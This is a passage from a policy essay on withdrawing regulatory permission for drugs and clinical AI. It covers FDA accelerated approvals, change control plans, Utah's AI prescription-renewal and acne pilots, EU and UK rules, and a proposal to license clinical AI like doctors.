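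On these figures, only a third of the incomplete trials were late, but this probably understates how often companies miss deadlines. A quarter of all the approvals dated from 2020 or 2021, so many trials had not yet reached their deadlines. A later study, also reported by RAPS, found that about half of confirmatory trials were late.

Early approval has helped many patients. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs early instead of waiting for confirmatory trials. These patients gained an estimated 76,000 years of life in total, an average of about five months each, but three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17% received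 one for a use that later lost its approval.

These results make it hard to reject early permission altogether. They also show how important it is to end the approvals that fail, because regulators can't tell beforehand which three approvals will provide most of the benefit.

### How quickly approvals end

Accelerated approvals of cancer drugs used to take much longer to withdraw than to convert to regular approval. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* describes a study of 46 approvals granted between 2013 and 2017. Over that period, the time from accelerated to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6, while the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because researchers who have followed a 2017 approval for only six or seven years can't observe a withdrawal that takes ten.

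The FDA also converted 63% of the 46 approvals to regular ones, although only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, AACR reports. At least nine drugs therefore received regular approval without the expected evidence.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug, and required companies to report their progress every six months. The law also shortened the procedure for withdrawing an approval when a trial fails. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes the old procedure as lengthy and unduly constrained by legal provisions. Companies can still appeal under the new procedure, but on a faster schedule.

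Two disputed withdrawals suggest how much time the new process can save. The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in October 2020, after its confirmatory trial had failed. The manufacturer fought the proposal, and the approval ended 30 months later, in April 2023, when the agency cited evidence that the drug did not improve newborns' health, as BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA’s Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* reports. Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, went through the new process, according to AJMC (2025). The FDA proposed withdrawing it in July 2023 and made its final decision seven months later, in February 2024. Its manufacturer also appealed, but it had less at stake because it had already stopped selling the drug in the United States.

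Withdrawal can be faster still when the company agrees. Zepzelca received accelerated approval in June 2020 for a type of lung cancer that had grown despite chemotherapy. In its confirmatory trial, patients taking Zepzelca alone survived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on older chemotherapy. The company announced the results on 12 June 2026, and the FDA withdrew the approval for that use on 30 September, according to Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*. The withdrawal took less than four months, but doctors could already prescribe the drug for this use for six years before the results were announced. Faster withdrawal would not shorten that delay, so the power to insist on an early start to the trial may matter more.

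The 2022 procedure applies only to accelerated approvals. In 2021, the FDA gave Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, an ordinary approval on condition that its manufacturer ran a further safety study. By late 2025, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients (Hilzenrath, 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*). Liver damage was one of the harms the study was supposed to measure, and the FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases possibly or probably caused by the drug. The agency now wants to withdraw the approval, and Amgen, which owns the drug, is defending the approval (BioSpace, *Postmarket research*).

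Tavneos may not be typical. RAPS describes a study of drugs approved between 2016 and 2023 in which companies had completed 76 of 88 required or promised trials by the end of 2023. But Hilzenrath found in FDA data that hundreds of studies were behind schedule. Both findings can be true, since a company can finish a study years late.

### Updates agreed in advance

Confirmatory trials take four years to complete on average. If a trial of an AI model took that long, the manufacturer would probably have replaced the model several times before the results came out. Yet if every update needed a new FDA review, companies might leave known faults uncorrected. The 2022 law therefore also gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them.

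Under FDA guidance, these plans should have three parts. The table shows them for a hypothetical company that sells retinopathy software for one camera and wants to support another.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the company intends to make | Retrain the software to read images from one additional camera |
| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with the results it must reach | Test on 1,000 new patients; release only if sensitivity is at least 87% and specificity at least 90% |
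| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control the risks | More clinics could screen patients, but darker images might hide early disease, so the company tests those separately |

The company submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews both together. Once the agency has authorised the device, the company retrains the software and runs the agreed tests. If sensitivity is 89% and specificity 92%, it can release the update without a new application, telling users what has changed and keeping a record of the results. If sensitivity is only 84%, it can't release the update under the plan.

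The same company could not use the plan to add glaucoma detection, however well the new function performed, because that would change what the device is for. A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives the example of software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer could retrain it as planned to raise fewer false alarms, but a new claim to predict instability 15 minutes ahead would need another review.

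These plans are a good model for evidence thresholds, because the company can't lower the pass mark after seeing the results. But they mainly cover changes the company wants to make. A plan can include monitoring after an update, but failing a later check does not automatically end the device's authorisation. The FDA would have to persuade the company to recall the software or order a recall under its ordinary powers, which it can do only if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. A regulator that wanted a device's authority to shrink as predictably as it grows would have to write the rules for reducing it into the authorisation.

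### General-purpose models and the FDA's 2026 guidance

A pre-agreed update plan suits a general-purpose language model badly. The plan has to list specific changes, but a new version of the model may change its answers to almost every question. MIRA-v2's results, for example, changed noticeably with the underlying model, although the agent's name stayed the same. The company selling the medical product often doesn't make the model, so it may not know what the developer has changed or be able to keep using the old version for long.

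Open-ended use also makes testing harder. Retinopathy software has two possible answers, so testing it on 1,000 patients can show fairly precisely how often it is wrong. A model that answers any medical question would need a separate test for each kind of question, and a better average score could hide a worse result for chest pain. This difficulty comes more from open-ended use than from language models themselves, so a company can avoid much of it by using the model for one narrow task. An AI that could only renew lisinopril or refer the patient to a doctor could run on a fixed version of a language model, and the company could test each replacement version on the same set of cases.

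Many of these products may never need a plan, because they fall under the exclusion for decision-support software. The exclusion has four conditions: the software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, it must support a health professional's decision rather than advise patients directly, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA used to treat software that offered only one specific recommendation as a device. In its January 2026 guidance, the agency said it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

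The same conditions apply whether or not the software uses generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images. A language model that suggests renewing lisinopril and shows the doctor the blood pressure readings and the guideline might qualify for the exclusion, but one that sends the renewal to the pharmacy itself would not. The last condition is probably the hardest for a language model to meet, because its written explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. The AMA has asked the FDA for risk-based oversight of generative AI.

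The 2026 guidance makes it easier to sell useful advisory software, but if an excluded product starts giving worse advice after an update, the FDA has no authorisation to suspend and no required follow-up study to consult. Hospitals and doctors have to notice the problem themselves, and the evidence on automation bias suggests that they may miss it.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tried to find such problems before it writes new rules. In 2024 it started the AI Airlock, which it calls a regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a regulator usually relaxes certain rules for a limited time for a firm that accepts conditions and reporting duties. The Airlock is more cautious, since firms test their products with the regulator's help but still need the normal approval to sell them. The first group included a Philips tool that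 uses a language model to draft radiology report summaries, and a service that monitors hospital AI for declining performance. Testing monitoring methods is useful because a fault must be detected before a regulator can withdraw permission over it.

In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new regulatory framework, which it planned to publish in 2026. The Airlock can supply the commission with practical evidence, but the few products it tests may perform better under a regulator's close attention than they would in an understaffed clinic.

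Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk AI includes medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. The people overseeing it must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The hospital or clinic using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

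Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a doctor to approve every decision beforehand. An arrangement like ChestLink's, in which AI reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, might therefore comply if radiologists checked a sample and could quickly turn the system off. Regulators and courts haven't settled how much checking would be enough. The duty was due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has separately proposed leaving most such requirements to medical device law, so the duty may change again before it applies.

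### Powers that make permission easier to remove

The drug record suggests that permission is easier to extend than to withdraw when the company resists or the evidence is late. Davis and colleagues doubt that new powers are the main remedy, because they think regulators who fail to act usually have the tools already but tolerate too much harm. The American figures partly support them. Of the 35 withdrawals the inspector general counted, 18 came between January 2021 and the reform, so companies and the FDA could end approvals under the old law when they wanted to. A faster procedure matters most when a company refuses to withdraw its drug, as Makena's did.

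An expiry date is another way to shift the burden, though it achieves little if the regulator renews the approval without the required evidence. The EU's conditional approvals for drugs last one year, and the company has to apply for renewal. In principle, a company that has produced no evidence loses its approval unless the regulator decides otherwise. But Davis and colleagues report that half of the required studies for these drugs finished only after substantial delays.

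European health insurers and their advisers made a more specific suggestion in *Payers' Views of the Changes Arising through the Possible Adoption* (Ermisch, Bucsics and colleagues, 2016). They wanted a drug's first approval to state the conditions for suspending it, including what happens if the company doesn't deliver the data on time. In their experience, doctors and patients protest when a drug is withdrawn, and ending payment for it can be even harder than revoking its licence. If the conditions are agreed early, nobody has to negotiate them with people who already depend on the drug.

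AI should be easier to withdraw than a drug in one respect, because a company can turn off software everywhere in a day. Evidence can also arrive faster than it does for cancer drugs. If an AI renewed thousands of prescriptions a month, there would soon be enough potassium test results to reveal a serious problem. But a clinic that has let its staff go, or whose doctors are out of practice, can't replace the AI in a day, so a regulator might hesitate to turn it off even if the law allowed it. State sandboxes, such as Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, and the proposal to license clinical AI like doctors therefore need a plan for who would take over the work.

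For lisinopril, a regulator could grant permission that expires automatically after twelve months unless the company supplies follow-up potassium results for an agreed share of patients. It could also suspend renewals once the rate of missed dangerous results passed a fixed limit, and require each clinic to name a prescriber who could take the patients back. The company would then have a strong reason to collect the evidence on time, which the makers of many drugs given accelerated approval lacked.

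## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI take part in renewing prescriptions, including those for lisinopril. The AI belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers free medical chats online and charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor. At first, a doctor has to approve every renewal. If the results are good enough, the AI can issue renewals itself while doctors check them afterwards, and eventually doctors check only a sample. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state would track safety, access and cost and publish its findings.

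### What Utah waived

The pilot is part of Utah's regulatory sandbox, which the legislature created in 2024. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a rule for one company, but only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

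Under the narrow waiver, Doctronic's AI may authorise renewals of Utah residents' existing prescriptions, and the division will not treat this as unlicensed practice. The division also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Patients keep their right to sue. The agreement expires after 12 months unless the state extends it, and the office can end it at any time for any reason.

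Utah cannot waive federal law, under which a pharmacist needs a prescription from a licensed practitioner. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that every prescription is issued under a physician's name and licence. This may formally satisfy the federal rule, but once the AI can issue renewals itself, the named physician may not have reviewed the case before the pharmacy fills the prescription. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. That lets the pilot continue, though the agency could reverse that position.

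### From request to pharmacy

A Utah patient who has run out of lisinopril creates a free account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose from the photo, then checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds records of filled prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.

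The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The patient pays $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by the law firm Dinsmore.

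The AI must pass the case to a doctor licensed in Utah if the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the drug may be causing a problem. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of the company's doctors. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

### The drug list and the missing records

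The original list had 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excluded controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

Despite the exclusion for laboratory monitoring, the list includes lisinopril, metformin for diabetes, levothyroxine for thyroid disease and spironolactone, which can also raise potassium. Doctors normally order periodic blood tests for patients taking any of these drugs. Surescripts shows whether a pharmacy filled the last prescription but not whether the patient's kidneys have since got worse, so the AI depends on what the patient remembers and reports.

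The state wrote the memorandum in May 2026 to decide whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' medical records. It rejected a strict requirement because many patients have no record to retrieve. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The state recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note the reason if they refuse. It argued that a strict rule would add little safety because the list already left out the drugs for which records matter most. But the list included lisinopril and metformin, which weakens that argument.

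The memorandum is more persuasive when it compares the AI with ordinary practice. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve a queue of renewals without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, using only the pharmacy's record. But an emergency refill gives the patient time to reach the prescriber, while a 90-day renewal may replace that contact. The memorandum acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term disease, which is what the pilot covers.

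For some riskier drugs, the state proposed rules that address the problem. Patients taking chlorthalidone, another blood pressure drug, would need a basic blood panel on file within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days. For blood thinners such as apixaban, the AI would first ask about bleeding, and later refills would depend on current laboratory results. A similar rule requiring a recent potassium result seems reasonable for lisinopril. The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate for headaches.

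### How many cases doctors review

The signed agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases passed to doctors |

Published accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. Dinsmore describes it as the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the agreement specifies the first 250 patients in total. The accounts differ because the state later changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medications now advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group, and still needs the office's approval to advance.

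The change makes the pilot considerably safer for less common drugs. If one renewal in 40 were for a blood thinner, doctors would have reviewed about six of them among the original 250. If the new groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will review 2,250 renewals before the AI can act first across the whole list. But the new rule counts prescriptions rather than patients, so one person taking three drugs from the same group could count three times.

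The agreement lists performance measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how often pharmacists refer a renewal to a doctor, but sets no required level for any of them. The state has therefore specified how many cases it will examine before widening the AI's authority, but not what results would justify widening it, which is the most important part of an evidence threshold.

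Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs, does set pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. These demanding targets give the company a reason to prefer reviewers who agree with its software, so pass marks work better when the company doesn't employ the reviewers.

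### Five months of results

In May 2026, the state published results from the trial's first five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. The physicians considered 69% of the AI's referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

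These percentages are easier to interpret as counts out of 1,000 requests. The table assumes that the 69% applies to every case the AI referred, and that physicians would have renewed the drug whenever they called a referral overly cautious.

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 87 | 193 | 280 |
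| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The AI and the physicians made the same decision in 848 cases. Software that renewed everything would have matched the physicians in 742, so the AI was clearly doing some useful sorting. But of the 258 requests that the physicians would have held back, the AI also held back 193, or 75%, and would have renewed the rest. The 75% is more informative about safety than the 91%, because it measures how often the AI stops when a doctor would.

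Doctronic had a second physician review the recommendations that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. On the figures above, the second physician agreed with the AI in about 43 of the 65 disputed cases, which suggests that many of the disputes were ordinary differences of opinion between doctors. Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* similarly report that the reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

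Only disputed recommendations got a second opinion, however, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 undisputed renewals and questioned 9% of them, another 59 would have been in dispute. The 97% figure therefore overstates the AI's performance, while the 91% figure may somewhat understate it.

Doctronic had reported an even higher figure when it applied to join the sandbox. In a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, co-written by the company's two founders, its AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81%. The treatment plans disagreed in four cases, so they agreed in nearly all of the roughly 95 cases where the diagnoses differed. This may be harmless, since several minor infections call for the same advice, but it suggests that agreement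 on treatment was an easy test to pass. The pilot's 91% is much better evidence about renewals, which the study did not cover.

### Why agreement can hide mistakes

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals in the first five months. They may have been conscientious, but their employer benefits when they agree with its AI. They also judged each renewal from the information that the AI had collected. If a patient taking lisinopril had a high potassium result at another clinic last month and didn't mention it, the AI would recommend renewal and the physician would see nothing wrong. The state would record an agreement, even though both were mistaken because the potassium result was missing.

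Automation bias could hide other mistakes. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, raised this concern in a June letter to the state's medical licensing board. It argued that agreement rates alone can't show that the tool is safe to use independently, and asked for evidence on whether the tool misses clinically important problems. Disagreements don't prove the AI was wrong either, since the physician may have been too cautious.

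A blinded review by outside doctors who have the patient's full record would give a better answer. The state could also add invented patients to the review queue, each with a known danger such as a recent high potassium result. Unlike ordinary agreement rates, this would show how often the AI misses a danger and how often the reviewing doctor then catches it.

The state asked how serious the disagreements were, and at about three months Doctronic had rated the reported cases as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office concluded that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled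 most measurements of benefit for later phases.

A change to the software could also make these results outdated. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. This would help many of the 87 patients in the table whose renewals the AI held back unnecessarily, but it might also approve some of the 193 renewals it rightly stopped. The office says it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution, but the agreement doesn't require a retuned AI to repeat phase one. The FDA's pre-agreed update plans, by contrast, require a company to test each change before releasing it.

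### What a run without serious harm can rule out

At three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. How reassuring this is depends on the number of cases. If each renewal has a probability *r* of causing serious harm, the probability of seeing no serious harm in *n* renewals is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* that makes this probability 5%. At any higher true rate, a run of *n* harmless cases would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. When *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

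| Renewals with no serious harm | 95% upper bound on the rate | Serious harms per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate of serious harm could be far below this bound, and for a routine drug it probably is. But even if Doctronic completed the first two phases without any serious harm, the state could not rule out a rate that would seriously harm 240 people in every 100,000 renewals. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without serious harm. The new rule for drug groups helps less than it might seem to, because 250 blood thinner renewals without serious harm would still leave a bound of 1.2% for that group.

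The 0.24% bound is too low for an AI working alone, because a doctor must approve each of the first 250 renewals. If the doctor stops a dangerous one, the patient isn't harmed and the AI's mistake isn't counted. Only the 1,000 cases in phase two test what happens when the AI acts first, and the bound for these is 0.3%.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every serious harm. Doctronic must report the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, but a patient whose kidneys fail may go to a hospital whose staff have never heard of Doctronic. If only half of serious harms are noticed, the bound doubles.

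Random checks in phase three would do little to find rare errors. If the AI issued 10,000 renewals in a month and ten were dangerous, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Random sampling works well for common faults, such as the AI failing to ask about allergies. To find rare harms, the state would do better to match all the renewals with later laboratory results and hospital admissions.

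An acceptable rate also depends on what happens to patients without the AI. Doctors also make mistakes when they renew prescriptions, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles to getting prescriptions, including their cost. An AI could therefore make some serious mistakes and still save lives overall. The agreement has no comparison group, so the pilot may never show whether the AI saves lives overall. Randomly offering some patients the AI and others a quick renewal by a doctor would provide much stronger evidence.

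### The licensing board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the programme immediately. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the AI was available to patients. They also argued that renewals are not routine, because each one is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or find that a drug has stopped working. They warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

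The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that other medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. The department also reminded the members that the board is advisory and suggested that they should have agreed on their letter in a public meeting.

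The state had the better argument about immediate suspension. As long as a doctor approves each renewal, patients are probably about as safe as with many ordinary renewals, and stopping would have kept the state from collecting the evidence the board wanted. But this argument applies only to phase one. The board objects mainly to renewing prescriptions without a doctor first reassessing the patient, which the state plans to allow later. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) raised the same objection in May, warning that human review would become occasional instead of continuous.

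The board's complaint about consultation also seems justified, because a board that licenses doctors might have noticed before launch that flecainide was a poor choice for the list. The state has since formed a working group with the board and asked for its help evaluating about 40 new proposals.

### Mello's assessment

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, published an early independent assessment in March. Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including review of the first 250 patients, referral of complex cases and a ban on using patients' data for other purposes. It also finds that there was little evidence of the system's performance before launch, and no plan for an independent evaluation or publishing Doctronic's own results.

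Mello also questioned who would answer for mistakes, since Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Even if the state's agreement preserved an injured patient's right to sue, these terms could have made that right nearly worthless.

Another of Mello's concerns, that patients may miss useful appointments, is harder to address. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and may then find a problem unrelated to the drug. A patient who comes in about lisinopril might learn that they are overdue for cancer screening. None of the pilot's safety measures would count a cancer that a doctor found late because the patient no longer needed an appointment. The limit on consecutive renewals reduces this risk, though a video visit may not replace everything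 a doctor would do in person.

The state has acted on several of these criticisms. It has published the five-month results, proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and the cap on claims, put Mello on its healthcare AI advisory group, and started an independent review of Doctronic's data. This response is encouraging, though it came after patients had started using the system.

The pilot has moved more slowly than its original design allowed. Fierce Healthcare found it still in phase one about seven months after it began. Its first 12 months ended in October 2026, and the state says the office must decide whether to continue it. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October.

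### First prescriptions for acne

By then, Utah had gone beyond renewals. On 5 October it announced a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can diagnose acne and write the first prescription (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The service starts at $4.99 a month. The state announced other pilots at the same time, including one for physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Three of the new pilots could eventually provide care plans or medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

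Writing a first prescription requires more judgement than renewing one, because no clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Utah has compensated by choosing acne, where mistakes usually do less damage. Nolla's AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, so it can't order isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

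Nolla's agreement also has stricter conditions than Doctronic's. At first, two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. The company can apply to switch to weekly retrospective reviews only if, across hundreds of cases, physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no case it should have stopped. Later, physicians would check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service and requires it to share data with outside auditors.

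The most useful addition is a rule for withdrawing the AI's authority. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event or the system fails critically, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having physicians review every prescription, even if nobody has proved that the AI was at fault. Doctronic's agreement, by contrast, relies on the office deciding to intervene. Returning to full review is less drastic than closing the service because the company can keep treating patients while it investigates, provided it still has enough physicians.

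Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law for permanent rules, which the office published on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. The law would divide clinical AI into systems that wait for a clinician's decision, systems that act under an approved written protocol before a clinician reviews the result, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Review would count as meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluated the specific output for the individual patient before it reached the patient. By that definition, even with a physician's name on every prescription, Doctronic's renewals would no longer have meaningful review once the pilot entered phase two.

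## The proposal to license clinical AI as doctors are licensed

Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, described Utah's pilot as giving "something that is not human a medical license", according to The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in *JAMA* on 29 April 2026, nine days after Utah's medical board called for the pilot's suspension, proposes such standards. Alon Bergman, a fellow of Penn's health economics institute, wrote it with Wachter and Emanuel, who agree about licensing although they disagree about whether AI works better with a doctor. An AI would have to pass the same exams as doctors and treat patients under supervision before practising under a licence that a regulator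 could revoke.

### From the exam to the licence

Bergman explained the process in an interview with Penn LDI, the health economics institute. A developer's AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in a clinic under supervision, in a period modelled on residency, with clinicians reviewing its cases until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. After that it would receive a one- or two-year licence for defined tasks in that setting, with monitoring throughout.

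A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the US health department would run the system. Congress would create the office and fund it through fees from developers, much as drug companies help fund the FDA. The office would set standards with help from the specialty boards and the bodies that accredit residency programmes and hospitals.

Federal certification would bind the states, but they would still make rules on scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. This division seems likely to cause disputes. A state could not reject a certified AI as incompetent, but it might forbid the AI to prescribe, so the same AI could be allowed to do different work in Utah and Nevada.

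Bergman wants the licence to cover a particular use of a model because the clinical risk depends on where and how people use it. The same model might be safe in a hospital with complete records and dangerous in a clinic where patients list their drugs from memory. A 2026 White House executive order suggests voluntary checks on some powerful models before release, but these are mainly for national security and would reveal little about clinical safety.

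### A clinic that has lost its doctors

Bergman's example is a federally supported rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. A patient who now waits weeks or drives for hours could have an online visit with a licensed AI. The AI might take a full history and recommend next steps, but it could not prescribe without a clinician. Some routine cases might end with that visit, and the AI would pass anything serious or outside its scope to a human.

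This AI would act autonomously when giving advice but would need a clinician's approval to prescribe a drug. It could tell someone with raised blood pressure to eat less salt and measure it again in a month, but it could only recommend lisinopril. The advice could be more dangerous than the prescribing. If the AI mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and tells the patient to rest at home, no clinician sees the case because no prescription is needed. The licence should therefore list symptoms that the AI must always refer to a clinician, as well as the actions it may not take.

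The clinic also lacks the staff the plan needs to review cases during the supervised period, approve prescriptions and take over difficult patients. Doctors elsewhere could do this by video, but their time is limited too. If 50 of every 100 patients needed a prescription and the AI referred another 10 to clinicians, clinicians would still deal with 60. Approving a prescription after the AI has taken the history should be quicker than a full visit, though the time saved depends partly on how carefully the clinician checks.

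Bergman argues that only autonomous AI can close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because AI that helps doctors work faster is limited by the number of doctors and may worsen burnout. This is doubtful for the country as a whole. The United States has roughly a million practising doctors, so if each could treat 5% more patients, the effect would be the same as adding about 50,000 doctors. The argument is much stronger for a clinic that has no doctor for AI to assist.

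Hurroz's *Six Reasons We Are Not Ready for Autonomous AI Doctors* (2026), a blog article, objects that poor and rural patients would be the first to bear the risks while better-off patients kept their doctors. That would be unfair, but excluding the AI would not give poor and rural patients more doctors. A trial in clinics that serve these patients could test whether the AI is better than several weeks without care.

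### The 2025 proposal and the editorial

Bressman had already set out the licensing idea with Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They thought independent practice by AI "may still be a stretch" and used nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision, as their model. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Dattani explains in *From Software to Practitioner* (2025) that device rules assume one manufacturer controls the product. But with generative AI, one company may build the model, another may adapt it for medicine and a third may add software that changes what it can do.

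The table condenses the parallels Bressman and colleagues draw, as Penn LDI presents them.

| | Human clinician | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | Accredited degree, national exams and supervised training | Tests of defined competencies, then a supervised pilot in an accredited centre |
| Scope | Approved services, patients and degree of independence | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy |
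| Local permission | Hospital allows specific procedures and can suspend permission | Hospital committee approves local uses and can switch the AI off |
| Later checks | Continuing education and periodic tests | Updated tests every year and reports on clinical performance |
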